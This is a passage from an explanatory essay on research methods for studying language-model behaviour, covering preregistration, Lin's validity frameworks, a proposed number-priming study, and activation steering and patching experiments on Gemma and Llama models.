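Separate conversations prevent carry-over only if nothing else connects them. A chat website may store memories of earlier conversations, and some research software returns a saved answer when it receives the same prompt again. Researchers can avoid both problems by using the model's API and switching off saved answers.

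With direct access to probabilities, the researchers need to send each prompt only once in each order. The main comparison then takes 6,400 requests per model and has 91% power. Some companies don't reveal these probabilities. The probabilities are also less useful for a model that reasons before it answers, because the final probabilities depend on the reasoning the model happened to generate.

Haase and colleagues note that rerunning the same prompt doesn't guarantee identical output, even at a temperature of 0, because the hardware processes requests in parallel and in varying batches.

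None of these features prevents selective reporting, which cheap experiments make easier.

### Two frameworks for psychological research on models

Two frameworks by the psychologist Zhicheng Lin, both first posted in 2025, address this problem among others. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin argues that stronger claims need more evidence. Using a model to classify text requires little more than accuracy and consistency. Describing the model's own behaviour requires evidence that the measure captures what its name suggests. A claim that the model simulates people also needs matching human data, and a claim that it works like a human mind needs evidence about its internal processes. The number study's claim is about behaviour and its cause, so it needs good controls but no human participants.

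The review also describes a problem that careful wording may not solve. In one experiment, researchers raised the price of a product from $5 to $8, and the model responded as if competitors' prices had changed too, so its simulated customers at first bought more as the price rose. Stating the competitors' prices in the prompt drew too much attention to them. A model could similarly infer from the number 1488 that its user is a neo-Nazi, and telling it that the user is not one would make the subject more prominent.

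The second framework is a practical guide. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, divides a study into six stages, from defining the claim to reporting it. Three pieces of advice matter most for priming:

- **Independent units.** The unit depends on the question. If a study compares prompts within one model, the unit is the prompt condition, and if it compares models, the unit is the model. Lin suggests at least 20 models for estimating how models vary, and treats results from fewer than five as descriptive. The eight models in the number study therefore can't support a claim about language models in general.
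- **Abandoned prompts.** Researchers should disclose every outcome, condition and model they tested, including prompts that they tried and dropped during development.
- **Staged preregistration.** Researchers first register how they will develop and check their measure. Once it works, they register the final experiment before collecting the main data.

The third piece of advice answers the reasonable objection to preregistration that nobody can write good prompts without trying some. In the number study, the first registration would cover the choice of numbers and questions, and the second would fix the 40 sets, the scoring program and the 6-point threshold. Velmurugan's study shows how to handle an unexpected problem. The first formula for measuring an effect failed a check on the smaller model, so Velmurugan recorded a replacement before collecting the main data and kept the failed version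 on file.

Researchers have many choices to fix before they run the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) shows this with a single anchoring experiment. Combining nine models with a few options for the framing, the anchor, the question and the treatment of outliers produced 2,430 versions of it.

Lin's worked example tests whether a story about individualism or collectivism changes how consistently a model describes itself. The sample analysis allows for variation between sessions and between test questions but leaves out variation between stories. By Lin's own rule about units, the study needs many stories.

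Parts of the workflow would also be costly or impractical. Testing 20 models is expensive, and models from the same company are hardly independent. Lin asks researchers to check that results hold at different temperatures, but they can't always set the temperature. Expert review and a full set of statistical checks on the measure make sense for a claim about a model's "personality", but are excessive for a study of which of two films a model chooses. Lin accepts that the workflow slows research down and that checks on one version of a model may not hold for the next. A small team testing a model that may be unavailable within months could reasonably skip much of the second stage. Keeping a log of every prompt and registering the main test take little effort, so every team should do both.

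### Finding a concept inside a model

If the dark numbers do shift the answers, researchers can investigate how by looking for a trace of the numbers' meaning in the network's internal activations, but a trace may have no influence on the answer. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether such traces influence answers using the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics. People who are losing at a casino tend to take more risks while the loss is only on paper, and fewer once the money has changed hands.

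Walsh and Barkett described such situations to 25 models and asked each for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. More than 53,000 replies contained a usable wager. The descriptions affected the models' answers differently from how they affect people's. For example, large realized losses led to higher wagers than small ones, whereas people take less risk after realized losses.

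They then examined one small open model, Gemma 3 4B. At layer 18, they averaged the activations for 756 prompts about settled outcomes and for 756 matching prompts about open ones, and took the difference:

direction = average(settled) − average(open)

If the model represents the distinction, a new prompt about a settled outcome should lie further along this direction than its partner. This was true for 91% of 756 new pairs, and for 81% of the 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment choice. The model's activations therefore contained information about whether the outcome was settled.

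To test whether this information controlled the wager, Walsh and Barkett added the direction to the activations while the model was answering, a method called steering. If it did, pushing towards "settled" and pushing towards "open" should have moved the wagers in opposite directions. Instead, both raised the average wager, by 7 to 15 francs for "settled" and by 12 francs for "open". The median change was zero in every case.

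Simply comparing activations with wagers would have been misleading. Wagers were about 84 francs higher for each standard deviation that a prompt lay further along the direction. After Walsh and Barkett adjusted for features such as the subject and the amount of money, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant.

The study shows that being able to read a concept in a model does not establish that the concept controls the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that this particular concept has no control. Walsh and Barkett also asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled. Steering should easily change that answer, but it raised the share of "settled" replies only from 14% to 20%, so the method may have been too weak to change much. This check also used a slightly different direction, and some of its prompts mistakenly contained the instructions twice. In the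 wager test, about a quarter of the prompts gave no usable comparison. Walsh and Barkett tried only one model and one layer, and they acknowledge that other settings might work.

Velmurugan had more success copying activations from one prompt into another. Each prompt told a Llama model that it loved a certain number, then asked for its favourite animal. Velmurugan copied the activations at the answer position and checked which prompt the answer followed. Halfway through the network, the copied activations largely controlled the answer in the 70-billion-parameter model, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 is full control. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the score was 0.04. Reading the activations without copying them had shown no clear difference between the two models. Copying a model's activations back into the same prompt changed nothing, as it should. The copied activations carry everything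 the network has computed at that position, so the test shows where the answer is settled but not which feature of the number matters.

The number study could combine the two methods in its open models. The researchers would use 20 of the 40 pairs to find a direction that separates dark sets from neutral ones, then test it on the other 20. Adding the direction to neutral prompts should make the darker answer more likely, and removing it from dark prompts should reduce the shift toward that answer. Random directions of the same length should do neither. The researchers should also ask the model directly whether the numbers have violent or hateful associations. If steering changes that answer but not the choices, the direction probably doesn't control them. If steering changes neither, the intervention has failed and provides no evidence about what controls the choices.
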